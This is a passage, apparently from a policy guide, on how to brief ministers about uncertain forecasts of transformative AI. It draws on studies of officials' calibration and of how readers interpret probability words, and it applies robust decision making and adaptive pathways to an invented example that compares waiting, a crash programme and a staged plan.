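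Bosetti and colleagues suggest several reasons why the policymakers changed their answers less than the students did. The policymakers were more confident in their first answers, and negotiators may have been reluctant to contradict their country's position. Some may also have doubted the emissions path they were told to assume. Ministers have public positions too, and they have more reason to hold back, since AI forecasts differ far more than climate model projections do. But showing the individual forecasts takes almost no effort. A briefer can draw a line from 0% to 100% and mark each forecaster's probability with a dot.

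### How good officials' own estimates are

Officials could rely on their own opinions with little harm if they were good at judging probabilities. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each official read 30 to 40 statements about world affairs and gave the probability that each one was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

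Statements the officials rated 90% likely were true only about 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Friedman scored them by the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so a lower score is better. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit of that knowledge.

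Officials presumably take more care over real decisions than over these quick survey answers. But a minister's first reaction to an AI briefing is also quick, and the Paris results suggest that first opinions tend to last.

A warning that took about two minutes to read improved officials' estimates. Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a page explaining that earlier participants had been far too certain. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for 643 officials who had not read it (lower is better), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even the officials who read the warning did worse on average than someone who always said 50%, but few other improvements to a briefing would take so little effort. A briefer could ask the minister for a private estimate before showing the forecasts, and mention how often officials who felt 90% sure turned out to be right.

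### When the public hears different AI dates

In March 2024, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how 2,440 American adults reacted to predicted dates for advanced AI. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three randomly chosen groups each read that experts expected AI capable of replacing many kinds of worker in one of three years: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said which government responses they supported.

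The dates barely changed people's views on policy, including support for retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income. The effect on worry is harder to interpret. The university's article says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job losses. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than an imminent date.

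The result is a reason not to quote only the earliest credible date to spur a minister into action, because the minister may not believe it. It does not show that ministers will ignore an AI forecast, since these readers had no decision to make and saw a single year without a probability.

### Numbers and words in a decision

Intelligence agencies have long preferred words to numbers. US agencies explained in a 2007 intelligence estimate that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". If that fear is justified, a minister who hears "20%" will trust it too much and act too readily.

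Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with 407 US-based national security officials, most of them military officers, and 1,458 members of the American public. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a mission to rescue hostages. Half read probabilities in words, and half read numbers from the middle of the range that each word officially covers. In one version of the rescue, analysts thought it was "likely" or "65% likely", depending on the group, that the hostages were at the suspected location. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

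Stating probabilities as numbers instead of words did not raise average support for acting in any group. Among 199 officials who read only the 65% version of the rescue, average support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Both differences are about half a standard deviation. A second group of 208 officials read three different scenarios. Overall, numbers did not significantly change their support for acting (a fall of 0.10), but on the 65% rescue it fell by 0.92, similar to the drop in the first group. Among the public, numbers lowered support for acting by 0.45 on average, and the drop was again largest for mid-range probabilities.

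One explanation is that people more easily forget the chance of failure, about one in three, when they read "likely" instead of "65%". The officials did not mistake numbers for certainty, so fear of false precision is a weak reason to keep probabilities out of a briefing.

Extra caution can also do harm, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, because acting on incomplete information is sometimes the right decision. A minister who sees "between 6% and 50%" may well ask for another study. The briefer should therefore put the risk of waiting next to the probability, such as the 4% to 26% chance that transformative AI arrives in 2029 or 2030, before a delayed AI inspectorate has opened.

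Numbers may cause more trouble for the people who produce them. When Friedman and colleagues asked participants to estimate probabilities, those who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of words, especially if they were poor at the task. A later, larger study by Friedman found no meaningful difference between answering in numbers and in words. An adviser who is new to forecasting should probably practise first on questions with known answers.

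Officials also have to make sense of several numbers at once. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) describes the intelligence before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. The CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the suspected house at 60%, while other analysts said 40%. President Obama afterwards called it "a 55-45 situation", and other accounts say he treated it as a coin toss. Reducing 40% and 60% to about 50% loses little. A minister who takes the midpoint of 6% and 50% will get 28%, which none of the three forecasters believes and which is higher than their average of 25%.

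### What readers hear in "likely"

For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries, working in 17 languages, what probabilities they thought IPCC sentences expressed. According to the SciDev.Net journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma, only 27% of answers matched the official meaning in a group that saw the sentences without percentages, compared with 40% in a group that also saw the IPCC's percentages.

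People mostly took the IPCC's terms for high probabilities to mean lower ones than it intended, and its terms for low probabilities to mean higher ones. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports Budescu's finding that the average member of the public took "very likely" to mean 62%, while the IPCC uses it for probabilities above 90%.

If someone briefing decision makers on AI replaced Cole's 6% for 2030 with "very unlikely" and Ames's 90% for 2050 with "very likely", many readers would imagine a higher number for the first and a lower one for the second. The forecasts would all seem closer to even odds than they are, and readers would see less disagreement between them than there is.

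Most people still missed the official meaning when they could see the percentages. Budescu told SciDev.Net that they may have mixed in their own view of how probable the event was. If so, percentages reduce the confusion but can't remove it, because readers are partly giving their own estimate instead of interpreting the statement. The Paris policymakers may have done something similar.

Some organisations will insist on expressing probabilities in words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood a scale better if its designers had first studied what the words already meant to readers. Such scales did better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence. In advice to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) recommended printing a numerical range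 beside each word and narrowing it where the evidence allows, as in "likely (65%–75%)".

Even the people who write IPCC reports don't interpret the IPCC's terms consistently. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts contributing to the sixth assessment. They asked for the lowest and highest probability that fitted various phrases, then checked whether both numbers fell within the official range. Many of the 346 experts who opened the survey skipped questions.

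| Phrase | Official range | Answers within it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (high confidence) | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely (medium confidence) | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely (high confidence) | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely (medium confidence) | 0–10% | 20% |

Under the IPCC's rules, confidence describes the evidence and should not change the probability. But when the phrase included "medium confidence", the experts gave wider probability ranges that were closer to 50%. Many of them were new to the IPCC, which may explain some of the errors, but few ministers will have had more practice with its terms.

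This is another reason to describe weak evidence in a separate sentence instead of attaching a label such as "low confidence" to Cole's 6%, although none of these experiments tested that.

### "High risk" within three years

Public warnings about AI often use words that have no official scale. For example, Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

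One official may take "high risk" to mean more likely than not, perhaps 60%. Another may take it to mean 5%, because a 5% chance of a bridge collapsing would be a high risk. Both readings are fair, because "risk" can refer to the probability of a disaster or to the probability and the damage together. If a measure is justified only when the probability is at least 20%, the first official would approve it and the second would not.

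"Takeover" is ambiguous too. It could mean AI systems seizing control from governments by force, or companies gradually handing over so many decisions that people can't take them back. An official who has just read the forecasts by Ames, Burke and Cole might even mistake Christiano's takeover forecast for a fourth forecast of transformative AI, which is a different event.

The time limit is the clearest part of the sentence, since three years from November 2026 is November 2029. Before using the warning in a briefing, an adviser should look for a probability that Christiano has given for the same event and period. If there isn't one, the adviser can quote the sentence and add that it contains no probability. Converting "high" into a percentage would present the adviser's own guess as Christiano's estimate.

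### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Advisers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. One IPCC author in the survey complained that people use uncertainty statements to dismiss the panel's findings altogether.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, studied this in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 members of the public in all. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One version put the number of unemployed people in Britain at 1,484,000. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

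On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 without any uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the words. Trust in the people who wrote the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19. Across the four online experiments together, the effects in standard deviations were:

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A range beside the best estimate | −0.15 | −0.03 |
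| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range therefore reduced trust in the number very little, and trust in the source hardly at all. Similarly, in the BBC experiment, readers who saw that unemployment was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the number less certain, but did not trust it or the statisticians any less. The word "estimated" alone did little to convey uncertainty. People's attitudes to immigration didn't affect how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures, which is encouraging for a subject as divisive as AI.

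A briefer who gives bounds on a probability without a best estimate may lose some of the reader's trust. In one experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000" trusted the figure less than people who saw no uncertainty, by about a third of a standard deviation. The same range beside a best estimate of 116,000 did not significantly reduce trust. The range "between 6% and 50%" also lacks a best estimate. Some loss of trust in such a range is appropriate, since it gives less information, and inventing a central figure to avoid that loss would be dishonest. Printing Ames's, Burke's and Cole's separate figures would give the minister definite figures without pretending that the three agree.

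Doubling or halving the width of a range also did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. A minister may likewise react to "6% to 50%" much as they would to "20% to 30%". The briefer can prevent this by adding that the highest figure in the wider range is about eight times the lowest.

AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, a summary of this research, concludes that expressing uncertainty to the public in numbers is "fine". That is fair for statistics about the past and present, the only kind that van der Bles and colleagues tested. Forecasts carry a further risk, because people can later decide that they were wrong. Journalists reported the *AI 2027* team's later dates as a retreat, even though the team had published its uncertainty.

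### A test with three readers

None of these experiments showed officials a range of probabilities for the arrival of AI, so a briefer can't be sure which version will work. An hour with three readers will reveal the worst misunderstandings. The readers should be people like the minister, such as officials from other departments who haven't worked on the forecast. Colleagues who helped write it already know what it is supposed to mean, and the Paris experiment showed that even well-prepared students can be a poor substitute for policymakers.

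Each test reader reads the statement alone, in the time the decision maker would have, and then hands it back. The briefer asks the reader to restate the message from memory, including the event, the date and any numbers, and then to name the decision it supports. Asking whether the statement was clear doesn't test understanding, because someone who has misunderstood it will often say yes.

Suppose the statement is "Our three forecasters put the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 at between 6% and 50%", and the minister is considering two measures that would work at once, a cheap one with a threshold of 5% and a dearer one with a threshold of 20%. Three invented readers might answer like this:

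| Restatement | Decision | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "There's about a 28% chance by 2030." | Approve both measures | The reader took the middle of the range |
| "The experts have no idea." | Wait for a better forecast | The reader missed that even 6% justifies the cheaper measure |
| "AI might take over by 2030." | Prepare for an emergency | The reader replaced the event with a more frightening one |

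The briefer could then rewrite it:

> By the end of 2030, AI might change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Ames puts the chance at 50%, Burke at 20% and Cole at 6%. We can't tell which of them is right. The cheaper measure is worth its cost under all three forecasts, but the more expensive one is clearly worth it only under Ames's.

This version is longer, but each change addresses a mistake a reader made. It needs three new test readers, because the first three now know what the briefer is looking for.

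Testing a statement on three people will usually catch a common misreading but will often miss a rare one. If a share *m* of all readers would misread the statement, the chance that at least one of three does so is 1 − (1 − *m*)³. That chance is 88% for a mistake that half of readers make, but only 27% for one that a tenth make, so a larger test is worthwhile for a statement that will go to the whole cabinet or the press.

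A reader who restates everything correctly but still rejects the cheaper measure hasn't necessarily misunderstood. They may doubt that the measure would avert as large a loss as the briefer assumes, or think the money would do more good elsewhere. The briefer should ask why before changing the wording, since the minister may well raise the same objection.

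## Connecting the statement to a policy choice

A minister who understands that the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 is between 6% and 50% still has to choose a policy. A cost-loss threshold shows whether a single measure is worth its cost, but ministries usually compare several plans and can revise their choice later. Policy analysts have a family of methods for such choices, called decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU). These methods start from the available plans instead of agreed odds, as does the approach that some climate researchers proposed for emissions.

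### Starting from the plan

Most policy analysis begins with a forecast and then looks for the policy that suits it best. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this "predict-then-act" and says it works well when forecasts are accurate and uncontroversial. When they aren't, people either argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or agree on a policy that fails when the future turns out differently. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds that relying on predictions in these conditions can undermine trust.

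The best-known DMDU method, robust decision making (RDM), runs the analysis in the opposite direction:

1. List the policies, the goals and the things nobody can predict.
2. Use a computer model to work out how each policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different set of assumptions.
3. Find out what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
4. Revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and test it again.
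5. Choose signposts, which are developments to watch for, and decide what to do if they appear.

A policy is robust if it performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of futures. Analysts use a model to trace the consequences of each set of assumptions, not to predict what will happen, so it is useful even when nobody knows which assumptions are right.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, tried this in 2007. Its existing plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested the plan in 200 futures that differed in climate, economic conditions and how well the agency carried out the plan. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of any shortages,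 was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

The researchers had varied six uncertain factors. A combination of only three explained the failures: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less water soaking into the region's aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

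RAND then tested a version with the same first steps, in which the agency would also check the gap between supply and demand every five years and take further action if it grew too wide. This version failed in only about 30 futures. The agency adopted it, along with more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, which reduced the failures to 25. A bigger package of early measures would have prevented nearly all the failures but was harder to carry out.

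Most of the improvement came from agreeing to check and adjust. Lempert and colleagues also report that the analysis helped win over customers who doubted climate change, because they could support the plan without accepting a climate forecast. But the failure counts come from a model built by the same researchers who report them. The counts don't measure how the plan has performed since.

### Moving the dates on the Thames

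Adaptive pathways, another DMDU method, focus on the order and timing of decisions. Planners identify the conditions, such as a particular sea level, under which each measure would no longer be good enough, and the measures that could then replace it. They need forecasts only to estimate when those conditions will arrive. If the sea rises faster than expected, they keep the same set of options and switch measures sooner.

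The plan for London's flood defences is a long-running example. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, describes its reviews in *Taking an adaptive approach*. It checks sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of homes at risk every five years, and updates the whole plan every ten.

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the results of the plan's first full review. The agency brought forward the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also brought forward the deadline for deciding how to replace or improve the barrier from 2050 to 2040. The chosen option has to be in operation by 2070. The agency favoured two options in its 2012 plan, but the review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together than before. The agency is therefore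 keeping all of them open until it decides.

A less conspicuous change may be the most relevant to AI. The deadline for upgrading defences downstream of the barrier is still 2040, but the agency now allows 10 to 15 years for planning the work instead of five, because it learned that planning takes longer than it had assumed. Planning therefore has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. A ministry could similarly spend months studying AI forecasts and still start too late because it underestimated how long its own legislation would take.

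The Environment Agency has continued its checks, and in August 2026 it added a summary of a 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) collection. So the plan has lasted more than a decade and changed in response to evidence, which many government plans don't do. It's too early to know whether it will protect London better than a fixed plan would have.

In *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) analysed 238 papers and concluded that pathways were moving from theory into practice. Haasnoot helped develop the method, so this is an insider's assessment.

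### Three plans and three forecasters

The same approach works on a small scale without a computer. Suppose a minister is considering three plans for transformative AI:

- Waiting, which means doing nothing until AI is clearly about to transform society.
- A crash programme, which means hiring hundreds of inspectors and passing emergency laws now.
- A staged plan, which means opening a small inspectorate and drafting the laws now, then expanding if agreed signposts appear.

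The next table gives an invented loss for each plan, on a scale where 100 is the harm from being completely unprepared for an early arrival. Each loss includes the cost of the plan and the harm it fails to prevent. For example, the crash programme has a loss of 40 if AI arrives late, because the government has wasted money and written rules for technology that no longer exists.

| Plan | AI arrives by the end of 2030 | 2031 to 2035 | Later or never |
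|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Crash programme | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Staged plan | 40 | 25 | 10 |

A plan's expected loss is the average of its three losses, each weighted by its probability. Ames gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, 20% for 2031 to 2035 and 30% for later or never. On that forecast, waiting has an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 62. Burke's probabilities for the three periods are 20%, 16% and 64%, and Cole's are 6%, 10% and 84%.

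| Expected loss | Ames | Burke | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 62.0 | 29.6 | 12.0 |
| Crash programme | 28.0 | 34.4 | 37.8 |
| Staged plan | 28.0 | 18.4 | 13.3 |

Cole would wait, Burke would choose the staged plan, and Ames would be equally happy with the staged plan or the crash programme. A minister who had to decide which forecaster was right before choosing a policy could be delayed for years.

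Comparing the plans by regret avoids this problem. A plan's regret is the difference between its expected loss and that of the best plan on the same forecast. The staged plan has zero regret on Ames's and Burke's forecasts and only 1.3 on Cole's, so all three forecasters could accept it. The crash programme has a regret of 25.8 on Cole's forecast, and waiting has a regret of 34 on Ames's.

Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what someone would have to believe to reject a plan. If the chance of arrival in 2031 to 2035 is 15%, about the average of the three forecasts, the staged plan has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is between about 5% and 52%. Cole's 6% is within that range, but Cole prefers waiting because Cole's probability for 2031 to 2035 is lower than 15%. A minister can judge whether the chance by the end of 2030 is between 5% and 52%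 much more easily than whether it is 20% or 25%.

### When the staged plan starts slowly

The staged plan does so well partly because it is assumed to start promptly. If recruitment and legislation are slow, it will do little good by 2030. If this delay raises the plan's loss from an early arrival from 40 to 75, its expected loss rises to 45.5 for Ames, 25.4 for Burke and 15.4 for Cole, and the best choice now depends on the minister's decision rule.

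The most familiar rule is to choose the plan with the lowest average expected loss. With equal weights on the three forecasters, the slow staged plan averages 28.8, the crash programme 33.4 and waiting 34.5, so the staged plan is still the best choice under this rule. To use this rule, the minister needs a single combined forecast, and therefore weights that everyone accepts.

A minister who can't get agreement on weights could take the highest expected loss that any forecaster gives each plan, and choose the plan for which it is lowest. Elga conceded that his argument about two bets could not exclude this rule. The highest expected losses are 45.5 for the slow staged plan, 62 for waiting and 37.8 for the crash programme, so the minister would choose the crash programme. The briefer needs to supply only bounds on the probability, because each plan's loss either rises or falls steadily the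 later AI arrives, which puts the worst case at one edge of the probability box. The drawback is that the minister ends up comparing Ames's view of the staged plan with Cole's view of the crash programme, and no one holds both views.

Choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret avoids that, because regret always compares plans on the same forecast. The slow staged plan's largest regret is 17.5, if Ames is right, and the crash programme's is 25.8, if Cole is right, so the staged plan wins again. But adding another plan to the list can change the order of the existing ones, even if the new plan isn't chosen. Suppose an official proposes an emergency halt to AI development, with losses of 0, 10 and 55. Ames would expect it to lose only 18.5, which raises the slow staged plan's largest regret to 27. The crash programme's stays at 25.8, so the minister would now choose it. The halt's own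 largest regret is 35.2, well above both.

If the briefer has given only scenarios, the minister can apply similar rules to the losses in the first table. The slow staged plan has a worst loss of 75 and a largest regret of 55, while both figures are 40 for the crash programme. The crash programme does better under both rules because they ignore probability. An early arrival would count just as much if all three forecasters gave it a 1% chance.

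| Rule | What the briefer must supply | Choice if the staged plan starts promptly | Choice if it starts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average expected loss | A combined forecast with agreed weights | Staged plan | Staged plan |
| Smallest worst-case expected loss | Bounds on the probability | Staged plan | Crash programme |
| Smallest maximum regret across forecasts | Each forecaster's probabilities | Staged plan | Staged plan |
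| Smallest maximum regret across scenarios | Scenarios without probabilities | Staged plan | Crash programme |
| Smallest worst-case loss across scenarios | Scenarios without probabilities | Tie between staged plan and crash programme | Crash programme |

Another common approach in RDM is to set a standard and count how often each plan meets it. If the standard is a regret of no more than 5, the prompt staged plan meets it under all three forecasts, the slow one under two, and the crash programme only under Ames's.

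None of these rules is right for every decision. The more cautious ones suit losses that a country couldn't recover from, and the average suits choices that a government makes many times and where occasional mistakes are tolerable. But the minister may not have to choose a rule. If the ministry could hire faster and bring the loss from an early arrival down from 75 to below about 60, the staged plan would be the best option under all three rules that use the forecasts. Improving the plan in this way is the fourth step of RDM and would probably be a better use of officials' time than debating decision theory.

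### Probabilities hidden in the choice of futures

One objection to these methods is that the choice of futures hides a judgement about probabilities, as it does in official AI scenarios. Readers could easily take "25 failures out of 200" to mean a 12.5% chance of failure. But if RAND had included more dry futures, the count would have been higher with the same plan and the same climate.

The same thing could happen with the AI example. Waiting is the best plan in one of the table's three periods. If an analyst split "later or never" into 2036 to 2050, 2051 to 2100 and never this century, waiting would be best in three of five. An analyst who wanted the minister to wait could present this as a robust result.

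Conventional forecasts can hide assumptions too. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a programme that compensated insurers after very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that without it Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 assumptions, including compensation of anywhere from 0% to 100% of uninsured losses. According to Lempert and colleagues, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation. In effect, the agencies had treated as certain something that many people considered unrealistic. Congress renewed the programme.

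The objection is sound, but it also applies to the alternatives. Analysts can partly answer it by publishing their list of futures and inviting critics to add to it. They can also report results that don't depend on how many futures they list, such as the finding that the staged plan is best when the chance of early arrival is between about 5% and 52%.

### Whether robust plans are too timid

A plan that everyone can accept may be too weak. If Ames is right, the slow staged plan has an expected loss 17.5 points higher than the crash programme's, and the minister will have chosen it partly to satisfy Burke and Cole. Staged plans are also politically convenient, because a minister can announce the easy half now and leave the hard half to a successor.

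Haasnoot and colleagues write that measures to adapt to climate change are often "too incremental" and too slow to reduce the risks. They suggest combining pathways with methods that start from a desired future and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. A ministry could do the same by describing what it would need in place on the day transformative AI arrived, then checking whether the stages of its plan would put those things in place.

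A robust plan doesn't have to be a small one. If an early arrival would do irreversible harm, the loss table should contain a larger number for it, which may make a bold plan the robust one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from this concern in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops, and keeping as many long-term options open as possible, rather than trying to win a race or slow one down.

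### What analysts have done for AI

Nobody appears to have published a full DMDU study of AI arrival dates, which would use a model to test several policies against many possible dates and show where each fails. A few organisations have done parts of such a study.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to connecting a statement about arrival times to a policy choice. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, with human researchers directing and checking them. It uses forecasts to organise scenarios and divides policies by how much they depend on the arrival date. Some are worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Others make sense only for certain dates. For example,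 strict safety requirements in the near term make sense if AI arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense if it arrives late.

Sarma and colleagues also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should be based on a model's capabilities before release, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can be based on measured changes in jobs and wages, but the government has to build the system for delivering it years beforehand.

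A ministry considering wage insurance could pass the law and set up the payment system now, at modest cost, and begin payments only when job losses reach a stated level. This approach depends much less on when AI arrives than starting payments immediately or putting off the design work.

The RAND report, however, is a framework. It judges which investments are robust without testing them in a model, so nobody knows in which futures they would fail. A proper test would be difficult because AI has no equivalent of the existing type of water-supply model that the Californian study could use. Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks validated models of how technical capability leads to social transformation. Without such a model, the losses in any table like the minister's are educated guesses, and the parties may disagree about them as much as they do about dates.

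Other groups have worked on preparation without modelling it. RAND runs crisis simulations about advanced AI, which Girven describes as a way for governments to "stress-test assumptions" and find blind spots before a real crisis. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* takes uncertain timelines as a core assumption. It recommends a staged plan for developers, in which they have "anytime" safety measures they could apply whenever necessary while they pursue research that could take many years.

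Some proposals on internet forums would also apply DMDU in full to AI policy. One is for software that would test think tanks' strategies against tens of thousands of futures. Another sketches models in which governments, companies and users respond to each other. These proposals are outlines and have no results yet.

### Signposts that leave enough time

A staged plan depends on its signposts. Each signpost needs a trigger, the level at which the government reviews or changes its policy. A good trigger goes off early enough for the response to work and rarely goes off by mistake.

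Suppose a ministry needs two years to set up an inspectorate, which must open before AI can reliably complete software projects that would take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. METR's figure for the length of software task that AI could reliably complete in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. If that length doubles every seven months, it will reach 160 hours in about September 2029. The ministry would have to start by September 2027, when the figure would be about 15 hours. If the length doubles every three and a half months, it will reach 160 hours in about January 2028, and the ministry should have started in January 2026, when the figure was less than an hour and a half.

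A 15-hour trigger would therefore work at the slower rate, but at the faster rate the inspectorate would open a year late. AI systems have already passed any trigger that would be early enough at the faster rate. The most serious weakness of signposts for AI is that they can leave too little time to act. On the Thames, a review every five years is enough to give decades of warning, but Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments will be too slow for AI if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

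Two proposed triggers are AI completing software projects that last several weeks without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either should lead planners to revise assumptions based on a late arrival, but both are poor triggers for starting slow work. Moving from two-week projects to month-long ones takes about one doubling in the length of project AI can complete, which gives planners between three and a half and seven months' notice. The share of research that AI has automated is also open to dispute. OpenAI's 46% success rate on some delegated tasks, for example, doesn't mean that AI has automated 46% of research, and officials could argue for months about whether the trigger was close.

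Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one of them led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are also hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI has crossed them. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend tracking several indicators and assessing them regularly, without committing to particular responses. The indicators include how well AI reasons about unfamiliar problems, how much AI research it automates, its measured effect on productivity, and its performance on tasks that matter to national security. Of these, the automation of AI research would best show whether Ames is right or Burke and Cole are.

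A ministry that only makes regular assessments may discuss each new result and never act. A sensible compromise is to make cheap, reversible steps automatic and leave drastic ones to judgement. For example, when AI passes the trigger, the inspectorate could receive money for fifty more staff unless the minister gives written reasons for refusing. If the trigger goes off by mistake, the country loses only some salaries. Any emergency law would still need a fresh decision.

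Signposts are also useful only if governments can observe them. AI companies hold much of the best evidence about how far AI is automating research, such as the number of experiments their AI agents run and the share of code those agents write. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments give themselves the power to collect this information, protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and write definitions that officials can update without a new law. A ministry that relies on a staged plan should probably take these steps first, because it will need the information to decide when to take the later ones.

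### Waiting for better evidence

Toby Ord warns in the Forethought essay that the uncertainty may not clear up until only crude measures are left, which is an argument for starting before the signposts appear. Winter and Bullock agree that if governments start building capacity only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have ...".

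One reply is that acting early has drawbacks that are hard to see. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones, hold back open-source development, and discourage research. These losses are harder to notice than a disaster that follows government neglect, because nobody can count the inventions that a bad law prevented. They also warn that the argument for preparing early can justify almost any amount of spending if taken far enough.

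Winter and Bullock come close to doing this. They claim that if governments accept that transformative AI may come in the near or medium term, almost anything that even slightly improves the odds of a good outcome will be worth its cost. That can't be right as a general rule, since two such measures may compete for the same money or work against each other. Their proposals are more modest. They want governments to prepare to regulate without yet regulating much, so that most of the cost falls on taxpayers and very little on AI companies. The objection about discouraging innovation is much weaker against this plan than against a crash programme.

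Another reply is that better information is valuable. In the minister's table, the staged plan has an expected loss of 19.9 on the average of the three forecasts if it starts promptly. A minister who knew which of the three periods AI would arrive in could choose the best plan for that period, and the expected loss would fall to 8.9. Learning the answer today would therefore be worth up to 11 points. But that information isn't available today, and waiting for it has an expected loss 14.6 points higher than the staged plan's. The staged plan also lets the minister use new information as it comes in, which is most of what supporters of waiting want.

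Some measures are better left until later because, as Ord points out, approaches that wouldn't work today may work then. By 2035 unemployment could be in double digits, and the public might demand regulation that no parliament would pass now. A law that named today's leading AI companies or set limits based on today's training methods might be obsolete by that time, but skilled inspectors and the legal power to demand information would still be useful. A government can therefore start with whatever takes longest to build and depends least on the specifics of the technology, and postpone the detailed rules.

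The earliest credible dates complicate the advice to start with whatever takes longest. Sarma and colleagues note that many of their recommended preparations would not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some heads of AI companies expect. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and put the quickest measures first. A ministry with few people therefore has to split its staff between quick and slow measures. Ames and Cole would both do so, with Ames putting more people on the quick measures and Cole more on the slow ones.

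In the minister's example, the staged plan is a hedge against an early arrival. If Cole, the most sceptical forecaster, is right, the plan's expected loss is 1.3 points higher than that of waiting, but if Ames is right, it is 34 points lower.

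## Writing the briefing and revising it as time passes

The minister deciding on the staged plan will probably spend a few minutes reading one page about the AI forecasts. A briefer can present the forecasts by Ames, Burke and Cole in several ways on that page, but each leaves something out.

### Four versions of one paragraph

A briefer who prefers a range of dates might write:

> Transformative AI means AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. We think there is an 80% chance that it will arrive between 2028 and some time after 2100, and a 50% chance that it will arrive by about 2039.

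The minister learns that nobody can name the year. But the paragraph hides the 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, which matters most to the decision. It also hides the disagreement, because the view it attributes to "we" is an average of three people's views, and none of them holds it.

With scenarios and no odds, the paragraph becomes:

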